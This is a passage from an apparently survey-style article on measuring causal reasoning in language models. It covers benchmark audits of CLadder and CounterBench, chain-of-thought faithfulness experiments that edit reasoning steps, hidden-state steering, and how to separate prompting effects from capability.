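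Everyday causal reasoning includes filling gaps with sensible defaults, although a careful respondent would mention the assumption. Removing the causal graph is a fair test only when the same numbers would lead to different answers under different graphs, as when severity is recorded after the treatment has affected it.

Removing numbers lowered accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance whether the researchers took out the first probability, the second, or all of them. They had expected accuracy to fall to 50%, since the remaining information isn't enough to calculate an answer.

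That expectation is too strict, because one number is often enough for a good guess. Suppose a question gives a recovery rate of 90% with treatment but leaves out the rate without it. The treatment probably helps, since most possible values of the missing rate are below 90%. If both rates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, guessing this way from one of them is right 75% of the time. The models were right 61% to 71% of the time, though their questions included harder types.

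A model can still use background knowledge of the subject when all the numbers are removed. The new questions appear to omit the absurd and nonsense versions that CLadder uses to prevent this. Better-than-chance guesses are therefore compatible with both explanations. An option to answer "cannot be determined" would have made the test more informative.

### Deleting single words

In the last of these experiments, the researchers removed one word or part of a word at a time from questions about overall probability, and ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each original and each altered version. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several words raised this to nearly 100%.

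These questions require a weighted average. In a CLadder example that Dai and colleagues reproduce, the probability of "zuph" is 52%, and the probability of "uvzi" is 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The question is whether uvzi is more likely than not. Its overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, so the answer is no. A model that answers immediately has to estimate this sum without writing out the calculation, and a tiny change in wording may change its answer if the estimate is close to 50%.

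GPT-5.2 seems to have had reasoning switched off in this experiment. It got 75% of overall-probability questions right with reasoning off and 99% with it on. The deletions are convincing evidence that its direct answers are unstable, but they provide little evidence about the answers behind the 91.7%, which it gives after working through the calculation.

CLadder's official answer to the zuph question is yes, which is wrong. Dai and colleagues checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems in eight. Two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous and one had an incorrect answer. If that rate is typical, even a perfect reasoner would score below 100%. The incorrect answers could be useful to an auditor, because a model that regularly agreed with them would probably have learned the program's patterns rather than the calculation.

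### Near-chance scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether success on CLadder carries over to CounterBench, a similar benchmark from other researchers. Eight runs with OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.8% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. Two of these runs had reasoning turned on. If the result is sound, it is the most serious evidence in the audit, because it suggests that whatever produces scores above 90% on CLadder does not transfer even to a similar benchmark.

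Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events with invented names. Half of the answers are yes. One question has these rules:

- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog happens if Druk does not, and it brings about Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough for Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox.

The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

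Chen and colleagues show an incorrect response to this question under CausalCoT. The prompt's first step is to write the causal graph as arrows. The correct answer relies on the fact that Plog depends on Druk's absence, but the arrow from Druk to Plog does not record this. The response then treats Plog as something that needs Druk and concludes that nothing further down the chain can happen.

Their own prompt, CoIn, avoids this by having the model write each rule out in full, including any "not" or "or". The model then applies the hypothetical change, works forward one event at a time and checks the result. The prompt also includes worked examples. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference, who had practised on examples first, correctly answered 97.75% of a sample of 200 questions.

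The scores on this benchmark depend heavily on how researchers ask for the answer.

| Model | Study | Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | Plain question | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CausalCoT | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CoIn | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 52.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 50.4% |
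| Olmo 3 7B | Dai and colleagues | Reasoning apparently allowed | 58.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 50.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Dai and colleagues | Reasoning apparently allowed | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 50.3% |

In published examples, the model responds to Chen and colleagues' plain prompt by starting with yes or no, so any explanation comes too late to affect the answer. GPT-4o scored almost the same with this prompt as with the one-word prompt. Several models in that study gave the same answer to every question of a given type, which guarantees a score of 50% when half the correct answers are yes. GPT-4o's near-chance scores therefore reflect direct answers, and it could solve most of the questions when it reasoned first.

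CounterBench also clearly supports assertion (b), that models with chain-of-thought prompting reason causally on unfamiliar material. Its names are invented, its graphs vary, and CausalCoT raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points without worked examples. The same prompt improved GPT-4o's score little or not at all on CLadder, where the model was also free to reason in the baseline. However, CounterBench's rules contain no probabilities, so its questions are closer to logic puzzles than to estimating the effect of a drug.

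A prompt that asks for one word less easily explains the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on, because a reasoning model can work through the chain before it answers. But these scores are hard to accept as a measure of what the models can do, because Dai and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 68% on the same benchmark with its thinking mode off.

Results on a similar task also make a real inability unlikely. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) gave models facts and if-then rules and asked whether a conclusion followed, which required deductions of up to 11 steps. In a simple case, Batman is kind and generous, anyone with both qualities is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly, so it follows in two steps that Batman is friendly. A second version replaced the adjectives with random characters such as "a#d}".

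GPT-5 answered all 3,600 questions correctly in each version, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% with ordinary words to about 65% with random characters. Even the reasoning models of 2025 therefore varied a lot in how much they depended on familiar words. Some of Claude's drop may come from formatting, because Roy and colleagues entered a default answer whenever a model's reply was still unreadable after five attempts.

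It would be very surprising if GPT-5 could follow 11 steps of rules without a mistake but GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, could only guess about a chain of nine events. The models may have given the same answer to almost every CounterBench question, perhaps because of how they interpreted the rules. Dai and colleagues consider some of the questions ambiguous, since "Blaf causes Ziklo" need not mean that Ziklo always follows. The one-word prompt may also have led the models to do very little reasoning. Counting the yes and no answers would help to separate these possibilities. Until someone explains the near-chance scores, they shouldn't count for much against the models.

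The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, which suggests that CounterBench also has surface patterns. When the rules use only "causes", removing the first event usually removes the last, so the answer is no. Questions with the answer yes usually have an "or" or a "not" in their rules, and the forest uses both words as features. High scores on CounterBench would therefore need an audit too.

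### Altering questions to separate recall from reasoning

Another approach is to alter existing benchmark questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) sorts original and altered questions into three levels, loosely modelled on Pearl's. Level one is the original question. Level two changes it without changing the reasoning it requires, for instance by replacing the numbers or adding an irrelevant fact. Level three adds a statement that revises something in the question, so the model has to work the revision into its solution.

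Suppose a farmer collects 20 eggs, eats two, bakes with six and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $24. A level-two version might begin with 30 eggs. A level-three version keeps the original text and adds an assumption at the end. For example, if she bakes with eight eggs instead of six, she earns $20. Another kind of level-three change inserts a condition, such as baking nothing on days when she eats more than three eggs.

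An automatic procedure makes the alterations. It turns a question into a short computer program, changes the program and runs it to get the new answer. GPT-4o then describes the change in words, and translates the new question back into code to check that the wording matches the changed program. Xu and colleagues applied this to CLadder, a set of school mathematics problems and two programming benchmarks, and tested models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks as the changes became more demanding. They conclude that every model they tested relied to some degree on recall.

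The level-two results are better evidence for that conclusion than the level-three results. If a model solves a problem with its original numbers and fails with new ones that are no harder to work with, it must have relied on something about the original. A level-three question is longer, takes an extra step and contradicts something the model has just read, so even a model with no memory of the original could do worse on it.

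The two levels test different things in CLadder. Its program already draws new probabilities for each question, so replacing them again only creates another ordinary CLadder question. A model that compares the first two numbers would pass. If the patient question ended with a revision stating that only 20% of treated severe cases recover, the first two numbers would not change, so that model would still answer yes, but the correct answer would now be no.

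## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Researchers can alter a model's written steps as well as the question, and they need to because a higher score under chain-of-thought prompting doesn't show that the steps produced the answer. Suppose a model answers the patient question correctly after writing that severity is a confounder, adjusting for it, getting 0.70 and 0.60, and concluding that the treatment helps. If those steps produced the answer, the model would have concluded the opposite had it written 0.50 instead of 0.70. But the model may have settled on "yes" at the start, perhaps because treatments usually help, and then written a calculation to match. Or the request for steps may have brought out something the model already represented internally, so that the steps themselves were unnecessary. The response could look the same in all three cases.

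*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares training stages of Olmo 3 on addition and concludes that accuracy alone does not show how strongly a model depends on its written reasoning.

### Changing a step

In the basic experiment, a model answers in steps, then researchers change or delete one step and have the model finish from there. If the answer changes, the text of that step can affect it; if it stays the same, the model either did not use the step or corrected the mistake. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls steps that affect the answer "true-thinking" and the rest "decorative".

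*Breaking the Chain* (2026) requires a model's answer to agree with its written steps both before and after the steps are edited, because a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) is stricter about what counts as a change. The new answer must be the one that the altered step implies, because an edit can also just confuse the model. Yes-or-no questions can't distinguish a model that followed the altered step from one that was confused, because there is only one other answer.

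Editing a single step can also fail to reveal that an answer depends on the written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on single steps revealed little, which the paper attributes to redundancy. If a response states 0.70 in three places and one is changed, the model can still recover the value from the other two.

### Right answers after wrong steps

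*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the steps and answers that models from 2023 gave on arithmetic and logic problems. In six-digit addition, GPT-3.5 made a mistake in the steps but still gave the right answer 65% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 74% of the time. In three-digit multiplication, GPT-3.5 wrote correct steps and then a wrong answer in 44% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 17%.

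The additions are good evidence that the written steps only accompanied the answer. GPT-3.5 got 96% of them right when asked to answer directly, so it didn't need the steps. The multiplications are less clear evidence, because the models often failed to collect or add up the intermediate results, and a model that depends on its steps can still make that mistake.

Altering the steps confirmed this for addition. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy.

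| | Addition | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Its own steps | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct steps supplied | 76.8% | 100% |
| Numbers in the steps altered | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Its own steps, wrong answer suggested in the prompt | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On word problems, the model's answer depended almost entirely on the written steps. On addition problems, changing the steps hardly affected the answer, but a wrong suggestion in the prompt changed it most of the time. Bao and colleagues call the first pattern reasoning and the second explaining. The same model showed both patterns, so whether a model's written steps affect its answer can depend on the task.

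None of these experiments used causal tasks. GPT-4 sometimes answered CLadder questions correctly after deriving a wrong formula, but many of those answers could be luck because the questions are yes-or-no.

### Answers settled in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted from its hidden state before it had written anything. The hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes internally at each point in a text. They recorded it just before the first reasoning step and used a simple classifier to predict the answer from it. They tested five small models on four kinds of question, each with two possible answers.

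The classifier scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written steps improved accuracy most, by up to 24 points. So the models often had an answer ready on questions where the steps added little, and less often where the steps helped.

The researchers also replaced the steps with either an ellipsis or misleading reasoning. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. On questions about anachronisms, misleading steps changed more than half of every model's answers, even though the models mostly didn't need steps to answer them. This makes the basic experiment harder to interpret, because a model may follow an inserted false step even if it didn't need the true one.

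### Difficulty and the type of alteration

Jia and Mu (2026) reported the largest of these experiments in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation, while others inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

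The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu attribute the rise mainly to difficulty, which they measure by how often the model gets such questions right. They fitted a statistical model to 28,584 of Gemma's continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation it explained, and the type of alteration accounted for 0.8%.

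Those two figures understate the importance of the type of alteration. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, and false statements only 18.6%. The hardest level in the statistical model contained only altered numbers, so some of the effect of combining altered numbers with hard questions counted as difficulty. A corrupted step seems most likely to cause a wrong answer when the question is hard and the step contains something the model is about to use.

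The exam questions give clearer evidence of the role of difficulty, because all 29 subjects used the same format and kinds of alteration. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. This fits the findings of Cox and colleagues, since a model is less likely to have decided on its answer in advance when a question is harder.

DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three trained to reason at length, was much less likely than the others to follow a false step. But the researchers altered only the numbered steps it writes after its thinking phase, when it may already have had its answer, so the low rates are weak evidence about the thinking.

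It is also hard to tell whether a model that still answered correctly had ignored the false step or corrected it. Another language model made that judgement, and it classified between 4% and 89% of these cases as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions.

### Rotating a hidden state

If chain-of-thought prompting only helps a model use something it already represents, researchers might be able to produce that effect without the written steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), using two models from 2024. Across 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% when it answered directly and 69% with chain-of-thought prompting. Changing one hidden state of the direct prompt raised its score to 85%, with about a tenth as much text as chain-of-thought prompting. The same method raised Qwen 2.5 7B's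 score from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain-of-thought prompting.

The method works on one question at a time:

1. The model answers in steps, and the researchers save its hidden state at each word or part of a word.
2. They insert each saved state into the direct prompt, in place of its last state, and let the model answer.
3. They compare that answer with the official one and label the saved state successful or failed.
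4. They average the successful states and the failed states separately, and subtract half of the failed average from the successful one. This gives a direction.
5. They rotate the last state of the direct prompt to point in that direction, keeping its length the same, and the model answers again.

The third step limits what the result can show, because the researchers use the correct answer to build the direction. Suppose each saved state tipped the model towards yes or no but contained no information about which answer is correct. When the correct answer is yes, sorting by that answer would put the states that tip towards yes in the successful group. The direction would then point to yes, making it look as if the states had contained information about the correct answer.

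Something like this probably happened on the causal task among the 25. Llama scored 53% on it directly, 59% with written steps and 83% after the rotation. When the researchers instead rotated the state towards the average failed state, it scored 11%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so the 11% suggests that the rotation largely determines the answer. Qwen rose from 56% to 86% on the same task, although a classifier could hardly distinguish its successful states from its failed ones on new questions (0.52, where 0.5 is guessing).

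The explanation works less well for tasks with numerical answers, where pushing the model's states in an arbitrary direction would rarely produce the right number. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. But the directions came from states recorded while Llama was writing out a solution, and its written solutions were already right 85% of the time, so those states may contain results it obtained by writing the steps.

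Mehrafarin and Konstas report two further tests, both of which left Llama at 46%, the level of its direct answers. One used a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task, and the other tried to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone. Nobody can yet use the method on a question whose answer they don't know. The experiment shows that a state leading to the right answer exists for most questions, but not that the model could have found it without the steps.

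### Causal questions

The causal task in the hidden-state study is Causal Judgement, from BIG-Bench Hard, which asks yes-or-no questions about how a typical person would judge causes and intentions in short stories. Jia and Mu also used it, and 72.3% of Gemma's 321 altered responses ended in a wrong answer. That figure is probably too high, because when two people checked a sample from BIG-Bench Hard, 14 of the 35 answers that the automatic rule had counted as wrong were right. These scoring errors occurred on tasks whose answers are words or letters, as they are in Causal Judgement.

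*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) tested models on causal questions from the same collection, pairing each question with reasoning steps written for a different version of it. Giving a model the original question with steps for an altered version lowered accuracy by 21 points for ChatGPT and 29 for GPT-4. Giving it the altered question with the original steps lowered accuracy by 27 and 48 points, respectively. Both models used the steps to some extent but relied more on the question.

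None of these studies tested a model on adjusting for a confounder, recognising a collider or calculating the effect of an intervention, so applying their findings to the causal inference in CLadder or on random graphs is an extrapolation. The findings about difficulty plausibly carry over, since harder causal questions presumably also make a model depend more on its written reasoning, but this needs testing.

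Researchers could generate pairs of questions with identical numbers but different causal graphs, as in the patient example. There, the effect of treatment is 0.10 if severity affects who gets treated, but −0.14 if the treatment affects severity. The model would answer each question in steps and give the effect as a number. The researchers would then replace the graph in its written steps, wherever it appears, with the one from the other question, cut off the rest and let the model continue. If the answer changed from 0.10 to −0.14, the model would have followed the altered graph.

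A second set of edits would change only the arithmetic, and a third would reword a step without changing its meaning. If the answers changed when the numbers were altered but not when the graphs were, the model would be using the written steps to calculate but not to choose a causal method. This distinction matters because much of the gain from prompting on CLadder may come from arithmetic.

The analysis should include questions that the model first got wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that leaving them out changes the result. Let A be 1 if the answer follows an edit and C be 1 if the original answer was right. Counting only right answers then changes the measured rate by

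Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two go together. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and follows the edit in 64 of those, but in only 8 of the other 20. The rate is 80% among the right answers and 72% overall, and the formula gives the same gap: (0.64 − 0.72 × 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.08. For GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points on arithmetic problems. Generated causal questions make the full count possible, because a program can calculate what every edit implies.

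To test generalisation, the experiment would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar graphs on which the model is equally accurate without written steps. Otherwise, the model might depend more on the steps for unfamiliar graphs just because those graphs are harder. If a prompt raised accuracy on unfamiliar graphs and the answers changed to match the altered graphs, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the written steps to make the causal inference. If accuracy rose but the answers did not change with the edits, the model might still be reasoning causally, and researchers would have to check whether it had corrected the altered graph or never used the written graph at all.

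## How to measure prompting effects separately from capability

Editing a model's written steps makes sense only once a prompt has raised its accuracy, and accuracy can rise for reasons other than better causal inference. A score on a causal benchmark depends on the model's ability, but also on how much of the method the prompt supplies, how long the model reasons, whether it answers in a form the scorer can read, and whether it trained on similar questions. Adding one worked example to a prompt can change the method, the reasoning time and the answer format at once.

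### What one success or failure shows

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites the safety organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail with a bare question and no tools but succeed with better elicitation. GPT-4o's score on CounterBench, for example, rose from 53% with the plain question to 89% with a prompt written for the task.

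To show that a model can't do something, researchers need to see it fail across many prompts, with enough reasoning time and preferably after some training. Lu and colleagues came close to meeting this standard for counterfactual questions, where neither hints nor reinforcement learning helped their Qwen2.5 models much.

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with a method the user supplied, such as holding severity fixed in the patient question. At the extreme, a prompt could contain the answer. Saying that a model can solve a problem "with the right prompt" therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the prompt may contain.

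One workable rule is that the prompt must stay the same when the correct method changes. "Think step by step" passes because it is equally suitable whether severity is a confounder or a step between treatment and recovery, while "Hold severity fixed" fails because it is not. CausalCoT also passes, since its text is the same for every CLadder question, but it narrows the choice of method by listing the ten question types.

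Even among prompts that pass, results vary a lot. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CaLM benchmark, tested nine prompts on 28 models, from the GPT-3 series of 2020 to GPT-4. The prompts included the plain question, a request for steps, solved examples with and without reasoning, and follow-ups that challenged the model's answer. No prompt was best for all 21 kinds of causal problem. One or three solved examples worked well for finding causal relations and for association, while worked reasoning was better for counterfactuals. Only asking for steps was not much better than asking the plain question.

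The paper also measures how much each model's accuracy varies between prompts. On questions about which factor was responsible for an outcome, this "volatility" was 1.4 for GPT-4 and 20.5 for Llama2-chat 70B. Testing with a single prompt would have given a fair estimate of GPT-4's accuracy on that task, but possibly a very misleading one of Llama's. Accuracy with the plain question was also not strongly correlated with accuracy when the prompt used three examples or worked reasoning, so a ranking of models under one of these prompts may not hold under another.

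Chen and colleagues warn that a poor score on CaLM does not necessarily reflect a model's overall causal reasoning ability. The warning is sensible and applies to the first of their own listed findings, titled "Causal reasoning inability".

### What counts as a direct answer

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the accuracy of reasoned answers minus the accuracy of direct answers, so it depends equally on both. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons that used direct answers as a baseline. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer.

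The researchers compare two ways of getting a direct answer. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working, but the model can still write anything. In the forced baseline, the researchers begin the model's reply with the opening of the answer and cut it off after at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves no room for reasoning. The chain-of-thought condition adds "Let's think step by step".

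The main experiment tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA). Each condition used 24 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout.

The models often showed their working when asked to leave it out. On average, 43% of the answers they gave under this instruction to each set of mathematics problems were longer than 16 tokens, and on GSM8K the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. A language model graded a sample of 2,525 of these answers for signs of reasoning, and agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. At most 1% of the short answers contained a reasoning step, compared with 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68%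 on MATH-500.

This spontaneous reasoning raised baseline accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions where the models gave long requested answers, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, which was more accurate than every other model tested on both sets of mathematics problems. With its reasoning mode off, it still gave long answers to 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions in the requested baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. Readers who saw only the 2.7-point gain could conclude that the prompt hardly matters to strong models, when the model was already doing most of what the prompt tells it to do.

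### Correcting for spontaneous reasoning

Ariel and colleagues offer a simple correction. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, F accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Assume that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Accuracy in the requested baseline is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain over that baseline is

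C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 the researchers measured. The next table shows the same calculation for 100 questions from each benchmark, with gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
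| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correction works less well across the 29 open models. The two baselines disagreed about which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought prompting in 84 of 406 pairs on MATH-500 and 83 on GSM8K. Replacing the gain over forced answers with the corrected gain reduced the disagreements to 24 and 48. The correction didn't help on HotpotQA, because many correct answers there are long names, which makes length a poor sign of reasoning, and because chain-of-thought prompting added little.

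The assumption behind the formula is also only roughly true. For the typical model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed just under half the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy. Many long answers only restated the question.

The forced baseline also doesn't purely measure ability without reasoning, because starting a model's reply can change its answer in ways other than stopping it from writing out its working. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for an answer alone, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked this way and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply.

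Answer format can also distort the baseline. When a larger Qwen model with 125 billion parameters answered GSM8K questions directly, it usually gave a bare number even though the prompt asked for the number in a box. These direct answers scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% when unboxed answers were accepted. The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with lenient scoring, so nearly 29 points of the apparent reasoning gain came from answer formatting.

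### Consequences for causal comparisons

None of the four benchmarks tests causal inference, so these numbers don't carry over directly to CLadder or random graphs, but the problem almost certainly does. Shrestha and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its CLadder score from 82.0% to 83.2%, but their baseline let it reason before answering. In Clarke and colleagues' study, where it apparently answered directly, it scored 71%. From that baseline, the gain would be about 12 points instead of one. In the formula, a score of 82.0% corresponds to GPT-4o reasoning in about 90% of its baseline answers, since (82.0 − 71) / (83.2 − 71) = 0.90. The two studies used different questions, so this is only a rough illustration.

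The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Models in Ariel and colleagues' experiments were more likely to reason spontaneously on harder questions. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, the odds of a long requested answer rose by 11% on both sets of mathematics problems. If unfamiliar causal questions are harder, a requested baseline will probably contain more reasoning on those questions. Chain-of-thought prompting would then seem to help less with unfamiliar questions than it really does.

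Solved examples can also distort the measurement. Five answer-only examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, presumably because the models copied the short format. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced baseline, where the models couldn't reason anyway. When a causal study compares worked examples with answer-only examples, part of the difference may therefore arise because the answer-only examples stopped the model from reasoning.

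Ariel and colleagues say that neither baseline is correct for every purpose. The forced baseline is better for testing whether written reasoning improves accuracy. To test assertion (a), that models do not reason causally without guidance, the prompt should contain only the question, with no instruction about showing working, because that is what a user who gives no guidance would send. When prompted this way on GSM8K, the open models gave long replies essentially every time. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models. For such models, a direct answer is an artificial condition, and a low score in that condition is not evidence for (a).

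### The interaction between prompt and shift

High accuracy on unfamiliar questions with chain-of-thought prompting would support assertion (b), but would not show that the prompt is what lets the model generalise. For that, a distribution shift has to do less damage with the prompt than without it. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = (gain from the prompt on unfamiliar questions) − (gain from the prompt on familiar questions).

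If the difference between the two gains is zero, the prompt helps equally with familiar and unfamiliar material. This is still useful, but moving to unfamiliar material lowers the model's accuracy as much as it did without the prompt.

The random-graph study by Wang and colleagues has enough data to calculate an interaction between prompt and distribution shift for path finding, where the shift is to larger graphs. The table compares the question alone with a prompt that adds one worked chain.

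| Model | Variables | Question alone | One worked chain | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 67.3% | 88.0% | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 17.7% | 25.6% | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 81.1% | 98.5% | 17.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 48.8% | 69.7% | 20.9 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o's score fell by about 50 points on larger graphs without the worked chain and 62 with it, an interaction of −12.8 points. For Claude the interaction is +3.5 points, which suggests that the worked chain helped slightly more on the larger graphs.

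The result for Claude reverses in the last column, which uses log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On the small graphs, the worked chain cut Claude's error rate from 18.9% to 1.5%, which multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 15. On the large graphs, it cut the error rate from 51% to 30%, which multiplied the odds by 2.4. The gain in log-odds was therefore only about a third as large on the large graphs.

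Both calculations are correct. Points are more useful to someone who wants to know how many more questions the model will get right. But Claude could gain at most 18.9 points on the small graphs before reaching 100%, so its two gains look more alike in points than they might without that limit. Because the conclusion depends on the scale, a researcher who picks the scale after seeing the results can pick the conclusion they prefer.

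The best solution is to match the sets of familiar and unfamiliar questions so that the model's direct answers are equally accurate on both. The sign of the interaction then depends only on which set has the higher accuracy under the prompt, which is the same in percentage points, log-odds or any other scale that preserves order. If the sets can't be matched, researchers should choose a scale in advance and also report the raw accuracies. Even then, the interaction has the same sign on every order-preserving scale if the prompt helps on one set and hurts on the other.

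The question-only scores seem to include harder questions, so a prompt with one answer-only example is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, adding worked reasoning to the example raised GPT-4o's score by 6.0 points on small graphs and 7.2 on large ones, and Claude's by 2.0 and 3.1. For both models, the gain was about one point larger on large graphs. With about 200 questions per graph size, the margin of error on that difference is around ten points either way, assuming the answers are independent. The data are therefore compatible with worked reasoning helping substantially more on large graphs or substantially less.

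The small graphs were not clearly more familiar to the models than the large ones, since all of the graphs were random and had invented names. The comparison shows how the benefit changes with graph size, which is only one kind of distribution shift.

### An experiment that separates the effects

A better experiment would combine every prompt with every kind of material. It could start from one set of causal problems and make versions with new names, new wording, a different causal graph and a new type of question. Each version should change one thing, so that a drop in accuracy has one likely cause. The prompts would differ in what they provide:

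| Prompt | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | No help and no room to reason |
| Question alone, free reply | Room to reason if the model does so unasked |
| "Think step by step" | A request to reason, but no method |
| Neutral text as long as a worked example | Extra length only |
| Solved example, answer only | The answer format and the rules of the test |
| Solved example with reasoning | Format, rules and a method |
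| Named causal method, such as CausalCoT | Part of the method, but no solved example |

Answer-only examples can stop a model from reasoning, so the researchers should also test both kinds of solved example with an explicit request for steps.

Researchers should test each prompt in several wordings and report the average and spread across them. Ariel and colleagues found that rewording only the sentence that asks for the final answer changed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs on GSM8K. Under the forced baseline, the same rewordings did so in only 1%. Researchers who want to use the best wording should choose it on separate questions, because picking it on the test questions inflates the score.

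Output length matters as well as prompt length. A model that writes 200 words before answering does more computation than one that answers at once, and the extra computation might help whatever the words are. One control is to have the model copy out part of the question until it has written about as much as it would when reasoning. If accuracy rises only when the text contains reasoning, the content matters. For reasoning models, researchers should give every prompt the same limit on reasoning and report how much of it the model used, since a prompt may work only by making the model reason for longer.

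Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model, such as their random forest, trained on the public questions. This comparison would be especially useful in an experiment with several kinds of material, where researchers could train the simple model on the familiar questions and test it on the unfamiliar ones. If it did well on both, the shortcuts would still work after the shift, so a language model's success on the unfamiliar questions would be weak evidence of causal inference.

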